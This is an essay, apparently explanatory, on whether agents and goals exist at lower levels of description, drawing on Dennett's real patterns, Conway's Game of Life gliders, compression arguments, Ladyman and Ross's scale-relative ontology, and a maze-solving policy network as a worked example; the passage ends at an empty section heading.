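# Do agents and goals exist at lower levels of description?

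## The question, and the levels at which a system can be described

An agent, in the sense common to philosophy, economics and computer science, is something that acts in pursuit of goals. People and animals are the standard examples, while firms, chess programs and language models are more disputed. All of them can also be described without mentioning goals. An animal can be described as a mass of cells, and a chess program as a list of instructions to a processor. Whether agents and goals also exist at those lower levels is an old question in the philosophy of mind, where it is usually about how beliefs and desires relate to brains. The question now arises for trained neural networks too, because people who want to know what such a system is pursuing have only numbers to start from.

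### One network, three descriptions

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a small network that steers a figure through randomly generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning. The network tried moves and received a reward of +10 whenever the figure reached the cheese, and a training algorithm adjusted the network to make rewarded moves more likely. At every step, the network takes in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing).

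One can describe this network by its weights, the about 3.5 million numbers that were set by training and determine how it responds to any picture. A complete description at this level lists those numbers and the arithmetic that connects them, with no mention of a maze.

We can also describe what the network does with a particular picture. It multiplies and adds numbers through a stack of layers, and the results are called activations. About halfway through, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16, for a total of 32,768 activations at that point. Changing the picture changes the activations but not the weights.

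One can also say that the figure wants the cheese. This description is crude but has some predictive value, which Mini and colleagues measured. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the figure sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the old corner. The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, and tried to predict the figure's choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The figure therefore follows a rough law that can be stated without mentioning any number inside the network. It tends to go for the cheese when the cheese is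 near and is otherwise drawn to the corner.

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, together with the states and laws that can be stated in it. Weights, activations and behaviour are three such levels. They do not form a single scale from fine to coarse, because a network's activations on a picture depend on both the weights and the picture. The general theory of levels allows for this. List (2016), in *Levels*, proposed a single definition to cover levels of description, of explanation and of reality. Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, in *Extending List's Levels*, restate a system of levels as a collection ordered by a relation that is reflexive (each level bears it to itself) and transitive (if one level bears it to a second, and the second to a third, then the first bears it to the third). These two conditions do not require the levels to form a single line. A level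 of description also does not automatically have a matching level of reality. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, designed his framework partly to clarify how the two might or might not be related.

### How the levels hang together

A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map that sends several fine-level states to one coarse-level state. For example, we can map the complete step-by-step record of a run through the maze to either "reached the cheese" or "did not reach the cheese". Many different walks map to the same result, so you can't tell from the result which walk it was. In a more famous example from physics, the molecules of a gas at a given temperature and pressure could be arranged in an enormous number of ways. Ladyman (2008), in *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics*, points out that when a hot gas pushes a piston,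 it is a common mistake to think the piston would have stayed put if the molecules had been in some other exact state, since many other exact states have the same temperature and pressure.

List orders levels by supervenience. A supervenes on B when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) puts it, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". If two computers have the same weights and are shown the same picture, they produce the same five probabilities, apart from rounding errors. The probabilities therefore supervene on the weights and the picture together, but not on the weights alone. If the program picks its move at random according to those probabilities, the move also depends on the random draw.

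It helps to state the base in full, because some facts depend on a wide one. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but being a dollar does not, since a perfect counterfeit has the same arrangement of ink but the wrong origin. Something similar may hold in the maze. Whether a certain patch of pixels stands for cheese depends on the game around the network, so inspecting the weights would not settle it.

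Every coarse-graining is a map *f* from fine-level states to coarse-level states, so the coarse level supervenes on the fine level. Because *f* gives each fine-level state only one output, two states *s* and *t* must differ if *f*(*s*) and *f*(*t*) differ. The converse fails when *f* sends two different states to the same coarse-level state, which allows for multiple realisability. In *Multiple Realizability*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Polger (2024) defines this as one cognitive kind or process having more than one relevantly different physical realiser, actual or possible. His example is memory, which is realised by the hippocampus in humans and by quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees.

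The word "relevantly" matters because some internal differences are trivial. If two channels inside a network are swapped and the attached weights are rearranged to match, the list of weights changes but the output for every picture stays the same. Hardly anyone would call that a second way of pursuing cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, offers a more serious candidate. It concerns a smaller network that collects coloured keys and a gem. In its later convolutional layers, this network uses the same channels for every target, at different strengths of activation, whereas Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese in their network. Both networks head for targets in a maze, but they do so through different internal processes. Their tasks also differ, so the comparison is suggestive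 at best.

### The glider

The Game of Life, a toy world devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, shows the same relations with nothing hidden. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either ON or OFF. At each tick of time, one rule updates every cell according to how many of its eight neighbours are ON. If exactly two are ON, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are ON, it will be ON regardless of its current state. Otherwise, it will be OFF. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls this rule the entire physics of the Life world. Given the present state of the grid, anyone can compute every later state without error.

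Some arrangements of ON cells freeze, some flicker, some die out. The glider, which has five ON cells, travels. Here it is over four ticks, with # for ON, in a window that does not move:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
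```

On the first tick, the topmost ON cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three go OFF, because each has only one ON neighbour. The other three ON cells have two or three ON neighbours each and stay ON. Two OFF cells have exactly three ON neighbours and come ON, one just above the left end of the row and the other just below its middle. This leaves five ON cells again, but in a new shape. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down.

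The cells stay in place as the glider moves. Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, compares the glider to a pattern of lights that moves across a scoreboard while the bulbs stay in their sockets. Eight ticks after the start, the glider has none of its original five cells. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that successive gliders "persist only structurally".

Steinhart uses a short program to define when a later arrangement is the same glider as an earlier one. The program takes a position, one of the four shapes and a number of ticks, and returns the shape and position after that many ticks. The two arrangements are the same glider if the program, started from the earlier one, produces the later one. The program contains the cycle of four shapes and the shifts between them but doesn't use the rule about neighbours, so someone could run it without having heard of the Game of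 Life.

Dennett describes the step from cells to gliders as a shift in what there is to talk about. At the level of cells nothing moves, because each cell is defined by its fixed place. One level up, there are lasting objects that move, collide and destroy one another. Laws about these objects are more convenient, but while the rule for cells has no exceptions, laws about gliders need a clause such as "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris can break a glider.

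Most ways of coarse-graining the grid do not produce a level with its own laws. For example, counting the ON cells is also a many-to-one map, but the count at one tick does not determine the count at the next. Three ON cells in a row become three in a column, while three ON cells far apart all turn OFF. Gliders do form a level with its own laws, because a glider's position and shape determine its position and shape one tick later, as long as nothing is in the way.

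### Three questions in one

The question "Does the glider exist at the level of cells?" combines at least three others, though it sounds as if it has a yes-or-no answer.

The question may be whether the vocabulary of the lower level includes a word for the thing. It has no word for the glider, because the rule is stated in terms of cells, neighbours, ON and OFF. Someone could define "glider" in those terms by listing the four shapes in each orientation at every place on the grid, but the definition would be an addition to the rule, and no cell's next state would depend on it.

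The question may instead be about composition, that is, whether the things at the lower level make up the glider and determine whether there is one. They do. Two grids that match cell for cell have the same gliders, so the gliders supervene on the cells. Supervenience alone would be weak support for this answer, because it means that two things vary together but doesn't explain why. Bennett points out that the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, simply because arithmetic never varies. The case for the glider is stronger because the five cells are its parts, and we can use the rule to trace, tick by tick, how they produce the next shape.

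The question may instead be whether the glider is stored in a distinct part of the grid. At any one moment it is, in five particular cells and their immediate surroundings, but no fixed part of the grid holds it over time, because the cells it occupies keep changing. Familiar things are similar. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook chapter, notes that people are not made up of the same biological cells over time either, and that hurricanes, which are patterns of air flow, get personal names.

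So the answers for the glider are no, yes, and "at each moment, but in changing cells". Answering only "yes, it exists at the lower level" would wrongly imply that someone checking the cells one by one would eventually find a glider among them, and answering only "no" would wrongly imply that the grid contains something besides cells.

The answers for the maze network are similar, but more of them remain open. Its weights are numbers, so a list of them doesn't contain the words "cheese" or "want". But together with the pictures and the rules of the game, the weights fix the probability of everything the figure does. It is harder to say whether the network stores the goal in a particular place. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the cheese-tracking channels to a high value, the figure often went towards the matching region of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked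 better than any of their edits, however, so they infer that the network has other cheese-seeking machinery that they did not find. And the channels they did find may record only where the cheese is, which is different from storing the goal of reaching it.

The glider is an easy case in other ways too. Ladyman warns that Life has a privileged bottom level, which fixes everything above it. He also warns that its patterns show up in only one kind of data, whereas the sciences identify the same object by several independent routes. He adds that the cells do not really interact, because the mechanism that runs Life is hidden in the computer. A trained network is partly like Life, since anyone with the file has every weight, which is far more than anyone has for a brain. But the weights are not a physical bottom level, because different chips can store the same numbers in different ways.

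People who accept all these answers about the glider can still disagree about agents. Some hold that an agent is nothing over and above its parts, so a full account of the parts and their surroundings leaves nothing to add. Dennett holds that an agent is a real pattern, a regularity that supports prediction using a description that is shorter or takes less computation than a list of the details. Ladyman, with the philosopher Don Ross, ties claims about what exists to a scale of length, time or energy, which would let an agent exist at one scale and not at another. On a more deflationary view, talk of agents and goals is a useful way of sorting patterns of behaviour, and "it wants the cheese" is true of the network to the extent that the figure's movements fit the description.

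## Compression as a test of whether a pattern is real

Dennett's original question was whether beliefs are real. He had compared them to centres of gravity, and two critics objected, one holding that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions and the other that they are obviously real. Dennett answered that abstract objects are easy to define, so the interesting question is which ones deserve a place in science. He gave "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, as an example of one that doesn't. Its definition is precise, but nobody can use it to predict anything. Goals raise the same problem, since anyone can define a goal for any system. Dennett needed a test to separate useful abstractions from useless ones, and he took one from information theory.

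### Bars and noise

Description length is the number of bits it takes to send someone a description from which they can rebuild the data. Dennett's data are six pictures, or frames, labelled A to F. Each has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row as ten black dots, ten white dots, ten black dots and so on, which makes five black bars, but it added random errors at a rate that Dennett varied. The simplest way to send a frame is the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and always takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map. Data with no such description are random, by a definition he borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

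In frame D, 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, so the sender can describe the bars in a few words and then list the exceptions. Dennett gives the noise rates but doesn't calculate totals in bits. Identifying one of the 900 dots takes ten bits, so a list of nine exceptions takes 90. At 10% noise there are about 90 exceptions, and the list takes about as many bits as the bit map, so this method no longer saves space.

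A better code uses short codewords for common events and long ones for rare events. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the best code spends log₂(1/*p*) bits on each exception and log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits on each ordinary dot. The average cost per dot is

H(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

At 1% noise, each of the nine exceptions costs 6.64 bits and each of the 891 ordinary dots costs 0.0145 bits, which adds up to 73. (Fractions of a bit are possible because a code can handle many dots together.) The totals for all six frames are:

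| Noise | Frames | Expected exceptions | Bits for a numbered list | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | B | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | A, C | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | E | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | F | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

These totals leave out the bits needed to describe the bars themselves, perhaps a few dozen. At 25% noise, the saving of 170 bits is easily enough to cover these. At 33%, the saving is only 77 bits, so the margin is narrower. At 50%, the description of frame F is slightly longer than the bit map. Dennett's remark that it would be "trivially longer" holds for the better code but not for a numbered list.

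The program started from the same bars for F as for the other frames. Dennett nevertheless denies that the bars are in F, because he finds the idea of an indiscernible pattern close to self-contradictory. So for him, how the data were produced does not determine which patterns they contain. He makes the same point in reverse with a second set of pictures. A program scatters black dots around five centre lines, then repeatedly picks a small window, three dots high, and gives all the dots in it the majority colour. No step draws a bar, but fairly sharp bars appear. Dennett thinks that even someone who knows this can reasonably describe the result as bars.

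### The glider, in bits and in computing steps

The test can be applied to a glider on a grid of 20 by 20 cells whose opposite edges join, so that a glider leaving on one side comes back on the other. A bit map of 40 successive states takes 40 × 400 = 16,000 bits. Someone who knows the rule for cells can rebuild all 40 states from the starting state, which takes 400 bits. The rule takes another 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's own state (ON or OFF) and its number of ON neighbours (zero to eight).

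A description at the level of gliders needs only the position (400 possibilities, so 9 bits), the current shape in the cycle of four (2 bits) and the direction of travel (2 bits), or 13 bits in total. The receiver also needs a short program for how gliders move, but the same program works for every glider.

Most of the drop from about 400 bits to 13, however, comes from the starting grid being nearly empty rather than from gliders. One can list just the five ON cells, and since there are about 83 billion ways to choose five cells out of 400, the list needs only 37 bits. Describing the cells as a glider saves another 24 bits, but for a single glider, the bits needed to state the program could cancel that out.

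The greater advantage is in computation. Finding the last state with the rule for cells means updating 400 cells about 40 times, which is roughly 16,000 updates, each of which requires checking eight neighbours. Someone who uses gliders divides 40 by 4 and moves the glider ten cells across and ten down. For a million ticks, the rule for cells takes 400 million updates, while the glider calculation still takes one division and a couple of additions.

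In a world with exact laws, the starting state and the laws already completely describe everything that will happen, and that description may be very short. If only bits counted, there would often be no reason to move to a higher level. But a higher level can also save computing, and Dennett's most ambitious example shows how much. He imagines a huge arrangement of Game of Life cells that works as a chess computer. To find its next move from the cells, you would have to follow a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly a billion billion updates. A person who knows that it plays chess can look at the position and predict its move by guessing the best one in her head. She may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

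### Trading accuracy against brevity

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones expects plain bars and accepts that he will be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his rule is so simple that he can place many more bets. Dennett thinks they are both right. Which pattern is preferable depends on how dangerous errors are and how much time and effort each person has for calculation.

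But if the aim is an exact copy of the frame, the shorter description is objectively better. Listing Brown's exceptions takes about 258 bits and listing Jones's takes 823, so Brown's description is shorter unless his rule takes over 565 more bits to state than Jones's. Dennett's tolerance makes sense because people often want something other than an exact copy. Sometimes they only care how much noise there is, in which case A and C show the same pattern, and sometimes they only care about the bars. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

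Whether a shorter description exists does not depend on the observer's interests or eyesight. If someone cut frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a base-sixteen digit, the result would look random to nearly everyone, but Dennett holds that the pattern would still be there. Frame F is an awkward case for him because its noise came from a pseudo-random number generator, and as he notes, anyone with a description of the generator can reproduce all of its output. So F does have a short description, made up of the bars, the generator and its starting number. Taken literally, the criterion implies that F contains a real pattern, though nobody could discover it by looking.

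The observer's role is to choose among the patterns that pass the compression test. Dennett goes further about people. He thinks two accounts of someone's beliefs could be equally reliable overall and still disagree about a crucial prediction, with no deeper fact to decide between them. This requires more than different tolerances for noise. There must also be no regularity in which account turns out right when they disagree, or someone could combine the two into a better predictor.

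### Does every data set contain every pattern?

The MIT Press volume *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) reprints Dennett's original paper alongside new work on physics, biology, economics, linguistics and cognitive science. Co-editor Tyler Millhouse explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter but died before he could. The contributors disagree about what makes a pattern real, and even about whether all patterns are real.

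McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that every pattern is real. Subtracting any pattern *A* from any data set *E* of the same length leaves a remainder *R*. Then *E* = *A* + *R*, so every data set contains every pattern at some level of noise. Scientists rely on this when they pick out different patterns in the same data. In measurements of the height of the sea surface, oceanographers find a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find that the sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, and that it differs by 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, which they trace to more local causes. Astronomers who studied starlight treated the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their data as noise, and Elizabeth Griffin later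 used those marks to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

McAllister concludes that we would need a principled way to distinguish patterns that correspond to structures in the world from those that do not. He rules out criteria that assume in advance which structures exist or that depend on our preferences. A rule such as "noise below 10%" would be an arbitrary convention.

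Dennett's criterion is less arbitrary than that. If we describe a clean frame of bars as a chessboard of single dots, exactly 450 of the 900 dots are exceptions. Marking which dots are exceptions takes 900 bits, and describing the chessboard takes a few more. Describing the frame as "chessboard plus noise" therefore saves nothing, and zero saving is not a threshold that somebody picked for convenience. Savings are also rare. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁸¹ descriptions of 880 bits or less, so fewer than one frame in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more in any given language.

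McAllister has a stronger objection when he says that the test admits too many patterns. Suppose we shift the bars one dot to the right. On a clean frame, the shifted bars are wrong at nine dots in each row, or 90 in total, and recording those as noise takes 422 bits. The shifted bars therefore pass, although nobody would want them in addition to the correct ones. Ladyman and Ross add a clause that rules out a pattern when a more compact one supports the same predictions. McAllister objects that this would leave at most one real pattern in each data set, while the sea has several. Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another as input. Such a measure can show what a pattern adds for someone who already has the others. The shifted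 bars would add nothing to the correct ones, but the Panama difference would still add something to the equatorial bulge.

McAllister also has an argument against compression itself. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern *P*, a second pattern, *Q*, has no cause, and *P* compresses the data best. If the other causes then change so that the noise happens to fit *Q*, *Q* will compress the data best, even though the structure still produces *P*. This would be a serious problem if the test were meant to identify separate causes. But Dennett has already accepted such a result for frame F, where the program did start from bars but noise drowned them out. And if *Q* greatly compresses the new data because someone arranged the causes to make it do so, it is no longer plausible that *Q* has no cause.

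McAllister himself concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure, because the world causes all of the data and so must cause each part that we can subtract from it. The step from the whole to the parts is doubtful. I can write seven apples as a hundred apples minus ninety-three, but that doesn't mean there were ever a hundred apples. The ozone case shows only that some noise contains evidence of something else, which is a much weaker claim. *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010) made the bolder claim that the world shows all possible structures. In the new chapter, McAllister leaves the number of structures open, though he suspects that there are as many as there are patterns.

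### The choice of coding language

Description length also depends on the language of the description. One could design a language in which a single bit stands for the exact arrangement of dots in frame F, which would make F the most compressible picture of all. Dennett considers a similar trick, giving each frame a name and sending only the name. He answers that a code has to work for any frame. Since there are 2⁹⁰⁰ frames, the longest names would need 900 bits.

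There is also a mathematical limit on how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages, one can write a program that translates the first into the second. For any data, the shortest description in the second language can exceed the shortest in the first by at most the length of this translator. A translator of a few hundred bits makes little difference for a record of millions of dots, but for frame E it could be larger than the whole saving of 77 bits. So the test is most trustworthy when the saving is large, and for small data sets the answer may depend on the language.

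According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse's own proposal in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) is that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. The language built around F does badly by this standard, because the interpretation of its single bit has to contain all of F. Some dependence on language remains, because we still need a language to measure the complexity of an interpretation.

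### Compression and counterfactuals

The maze network from the previous section lets us apply the test to talk of goals. Recording whether the figure went to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes takes about 5,000 bits. "It always goes for the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, which reduces the record to about 4,300 bits. The rule based on the three distances is right 82.4% of the time and reduces it to about 3,400, plus the bits needed to state the rule. So, for someone who already has the mazes, this rough law about attraction to cheese and corner describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

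But compressing a record does not by itself show what would have happened in other circumstances. The cheese was always near the top right corner in the training runs, so "it heads for the cheese" and "it heads for the top right corner" would predict nearly the same moves and compress a record of only those runs about equally well. They imply different moves in a maze with the cheese at the bottom left.

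Ladyman therefore holds that a good scientific description must not only capture a regularity but also support explanation, prediction and claims about what would have happened otherwise. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. Dennett's bets on the next dot already require some success with new data. McAllister replies that a failed prediction proves little, since the old pattern is always present in the new data with more noise, and we just revise our estimate of how much. But as with the chessboard, a pattern can fail so badly on new data that it does no better than chance, and then using it no longer shortens the description.

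A pattern can predict well without showing what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, so barometer readings shorten a record of the weather, but pushing the needle up by hand won't keep the storm away. Dennett claims in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the sort he has in mind has also found a causal power, because one can test it by varying things. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of its letters matters less than changing what people take it to mean. The example is convincing because it includes what happens when things are varied. Without that, the sign might predict a crowd without causing it, as the barometer does with the storm.

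### How far nature resembles the Game of Life

Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a good introduction to real patterns but a poor model of nature. Besides the privileged bottom level, the hidden mechanism and the single kind of data, he points out that real wholes depend on how their parts act on one another, as a protein's function depends on its amino acid sequence and shape. He also thinks gliders are not genuine causes. Living things resemble gliders in outlasting the material they are made of, but they have to exploit physical and chemical mechanisms to do so.

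The sciences also classify the same things in several ways that cut across each other, and their objects turn up in many settings. Temperature, for example, matters in many contexts besides gases. Physicists and chemists finally accepted that atoms exist when very different methods gave matching figures for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. This suggests also checking whether a supposed pattern can be found by independent means.

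The most important point for the compression test is that scientific patterns lose information. The ideal gas laws use three quantities to describe a system with about 10²³ degrees of freedom, the independent quantities that fix its exact state. We can recover the molecules' behaviour from those three quantities only approximately or probabilistically. This raises a problem for Dennett's wording, because someone who wants to send the exact position of every molecule must still send nearly the whole list, even if the recipient knows the temperature and pressure. The gas laws are very short only if we have already decided to ignore most of the details, and that decision seems to be up to us.

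Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, replaces description length with usefulness, so that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, identifies this reliance on usefulness as one of the philosophical assumptions behind Wallace's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the patterns are worlds. Wallace acknowledges that it is unclear what the word "real" adds, because a scientist who applies it to useful patterns does nothing differently from one who uses them without the label.

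Wallace's answer begins with a sealed box of fluid containing about 10²⁴ atoms. An exact description would take six numbers for each atom. Physicists can show that some quantities derived from these numbers approximately obey their own equations, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which do not mention individual atoms. Wallace regards this as a mathematical result rather than a matter of convenience. Convenience comes in when we put the equations into words, for example when we decide whether to treat density or mass as the more basic property, which the equations leave open. The Game of Life is similar to nature in this respect. The count of ON cells showed that what is left after we ignore the details need not follow laws of its own, and having different interests would not change that.

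## Existence relative to a scale

The laws of gliders hold only over a certain range of sizes and times, and don't apply to a single cell watched for a single tick. Ladyman gives a similar example from physics. A few gas particles in a vast container still obey the laws for particles, but they are nothing like an ideal gas. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), he and Ross generalized such observations, arguing that ontology, or what there is, "is scale relative in respect of both space and time". On their view, there are no cats at the quantum scale and no mountains at astrophysical scales.

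### Rainforest and desert

Ladyman and Ross combine this thesis with a definition of existence: "To be is to be a real pattern". Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote the full passage in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*. A real pattern must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, meaning it supports predictions beyond the data already collected. It must encode information about some structure more efficiently than a bit map does, which is Dennett's compression test. And from at least one such perspective, the pattern must be necessary for tracking some aspect of the structure.

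A perspective here is a physical situation rather than an opinion. Ladyman explains that the users of a theory are part of the world they describe, so they need channels to receive information and internal states to compute with. They don't need to understand what they have found. Astronomers around 1900 sorted stars by the lines in their spectra without knowing what the lines meant, and their classification is still used with some changes.

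Ross called a view of this kind "rainforest realism" in 2000. Ladyman and Lorenzetti use the name for the combination of real patterns, scale relativity and realism about "modal structure", which means laws, causes and facts about what would happen in other circumstances. The rainforest contrasts with the desert landscape of the philosopher W. V. Quine. He held that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to whatever must exist for its "there is" sentences to be true, and he imagined rewriting all of science as one theory that requires only physical objects and sets of them to exist.

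Ladyman objects that fundamental physics is incomplete, so this picture of the world currently has no content. He also doubts that the sciences could share a single domain of things for their variables to range over. In one theory an iron bar is continuous matter, and in another it is a lattice of atoms. A combined list of what exists would have to include both a bar without gaps and a bar with gaps, in the same place.

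Yudkowsky (2008), in *Reductionism*, defends a popular version of the view that only the bottom level is real. He argues that our models of the world have many levels but the world itself has only one. An engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747's flight may not represent quarks at all, and a model built from quarks could in principle predict the flight without explicitly representing the wings. Someone could still work out from the quark model where the wings were, but he concludes that "there is only the most basic level", and that the laws of physics contain no additional causes corresponding to wings or lift.

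Yudkowsky accepts that the wings supervene on the particles, but he disagrees with rainforest realists because he treats levels as a fact about maps only. One reader, Joshua Fox, replied under the post that something in the real world must make it feasible to draw the map. This seems right, since no mapmaker's choice could give the count of ON cells the kind of laws that gliders have. Fox's point is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that wings are not something added to the particles.

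Another reader, Aaron Boyden, asked how we know that there is a most basic level. Yudkowsky's candidates are elementary particle fields and fundamental forces. But Wallace points out that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, is a low-energy, large-scale approximation to something physicists can only speculate about. Anyone who treats all higher levels as convenient fictions must therefore say the same about electrons, and about every other entity in any theory that has ever passed a test. Yudkowsky could reply that a wing exists as long as it is implicit in the bottom level, whatever that turns out to be, but then he and the rainforest realists would disagree about little more than the word "level".

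### What "no cats at the quantum scale" could mean

Suppose someone says that a four-kilogram cat, made of roughly 4 × 10²⁶ atoms, does not exist at the quantum scale.

People who say that cats don't exist at the scale of electrons and nuclei may mean only that the theory for that scale describes things like electrons, nuclei and fields, and doesn't mention cats. This is true but trivial, since the rule of Conway's Game of Life doesn't mention gliders either. It would worry only someone who, like Quine, wants a single theory to list everything that exists.

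They may instead mean that no measurement at that scale detects a cat. An instrument measuring a region a ten-billionth of a metre wide might register a carbon atom in a whisker, but a carbon atom in the chair could give the same reading. The claim is empirical, and it is true of any single reading but much less plausible for all possible readings together. One could in principle calculate where the whiskers are from enough readings across the whole animal, as with the wings of the 747.

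A telescope that can't resolve anything smaller than a planet gives the same image whether or not the planet has mountains, and taking more images with it won't help. Ladyman and Ross's mountain example therefore differs from their cat example, because the coarse record has no information about the mountains, while the fine record still has the information about the cat in a form that is very hard to read.

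A stronger version of the claim about measurement is that some portions of the world are too small or too brief to contain a cat at all, whatever instrument is used. In chemistry, a nucleus counts as an element only if it lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and some superheavy nuclei may decay before they can acquire the outer electrons that would give them chemical properties. Limits like these can be important discoveries, but they are limits on how much space and time a thing needs, and a thing that needs a certain amount of both can still exist without qualification.

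The bold reading is that existence itself takes a scale as an argument. "There is a cat on the chair" would then be incomplete, like "Bristol is west of". The complete claims would be that there is a cat at the scale of a metre, which is true, and that there is a cat at the scale of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is false. There would be no further fact about whether there is a cat. (The next section considers the similar proposal that things exist only relative to a time.)

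This reading has trouble with the fact that the cat is made of atoms. "These atoms make up that cat" mentions things from two scales, and it is unclear at which scale the sentence is true. Wallace says that physicists don't normally talk about entities from both scales at once, but he allows exceptions, such as a subatomic particle that leaves a trail in the vapour of a cloud chamber. Ladyman holds that the relations between scales are themselves systematic and support predictions. Science can then describe such cases, but these relations also suggest that some truths don't belong to any one scale.

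The definition of a real pattern doesn't require the bold reading either. Let *P*(*x*, *s*) mean that *x* meets the conditions from a perspective at scale *s*. The definition requires at least one such perspective, so *x* is real if and only if *P*(*x*, *s*) holds for some *s*. The cat meets the conditions at the scale of a metre, so it is real, and this conclusion is not relative to a scale. *P*(cat, *s*) is false for many other values of *s*, but this only shows at which scales the concept of a cat helps with prediction.

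Some of Ladyman's own evidence also supports only a weaker claim than the bold reading. He points out that there is no ordinary matter at very high temperatures, only plasma, and that there was none in the very early universe. But the early universe contained no cats at any scale. These examples concern physical conditions such as temperature, which don't change when we describe the cat on the chair in more detail.

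The bold reading is appealing partly because it might remove contradictions. Newton's theory describes gravity as a force and works extremely well within its range, but gravity is not a force in general relativity. Juha Saatsi has used this case against the related view that we should believe in the entities of any theory that works within its range. That view would apparently require us to believe both that there is a gravitational force and that there isn't. Ladyman and Lorenzetti think scale relativity provides the basis for a reply. If existence itself is relative to a scale, a force can exist at one scale and not at another without contradiction.

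But general relativity also covers the planets and falling apples for which Newton's theory works. It applies to artillery shells too, and gives a slightly better answer than Newtonian mechanics does. *Reductionism* includes a story about a man who said he had been a naval gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for shells, because Newtonian mechanics governs things at that speed. Someone who used scale to give the two theories of gravity separate domains would be making the same mistake. It would be better to say which regularities in Newton's theory are still real patterns when we describe the same apple with general relativity, and that doesn't require existence to be relative.

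### Several kinds of scale

In his later work, Ladyman counts the number of parts and the number of interactions between them as kinds of scale, along with length, time and energy. These scales don't always vary together. Higher energies correspond to shorter lengths in particle physics but not in gravitational physics. The number of parts can also matter independently of their density. The best vacuum ever made on Earth contains more atoms per unit of volume than the gases that astrophysicists study, so whether we should say that a region contains a gas depends on the scale we are considering.

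Ladyman also rejects the idea that levels form a single ladder from physics up to psychology. Cells are parts of organisms, but some organisms are single cells. Endocrinology covers both the thyroid gland and iodine. Levels can also differ without differing in size. His examples are microeconomics and macroeconomics, which need not correspond to different lengths, and individual organisms and species, which he describes as being at different levels of abstraction.

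Token identity is the claim that each particular higher-level thing is identical to some particular lower-level thing. On this view, the pressure of the gas in a cylinder might just be a particular arrangement of molecules. Ladyman disagrees, because pressure is an average over a volume and a short period, and it moves pistons, which a set of instantaneous states can't do. This is a good argument against identifying the pressure with the arrangement at any instant, but it is less convincing against identifying it with everything the molecules do during that period, since that does move the piston.

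Levels of description are not arbitrary. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a body a "material particle" if the distances between its parts could be neglected for the purposes of the investigation, so even a planet can count as one. Ladyman comments that although Maxwell mentions purposes, the world determines which descriptions work. For example, classical mechanics would not be useful for describing electrons, whatever our purpose.

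### What the patterns are patterns in

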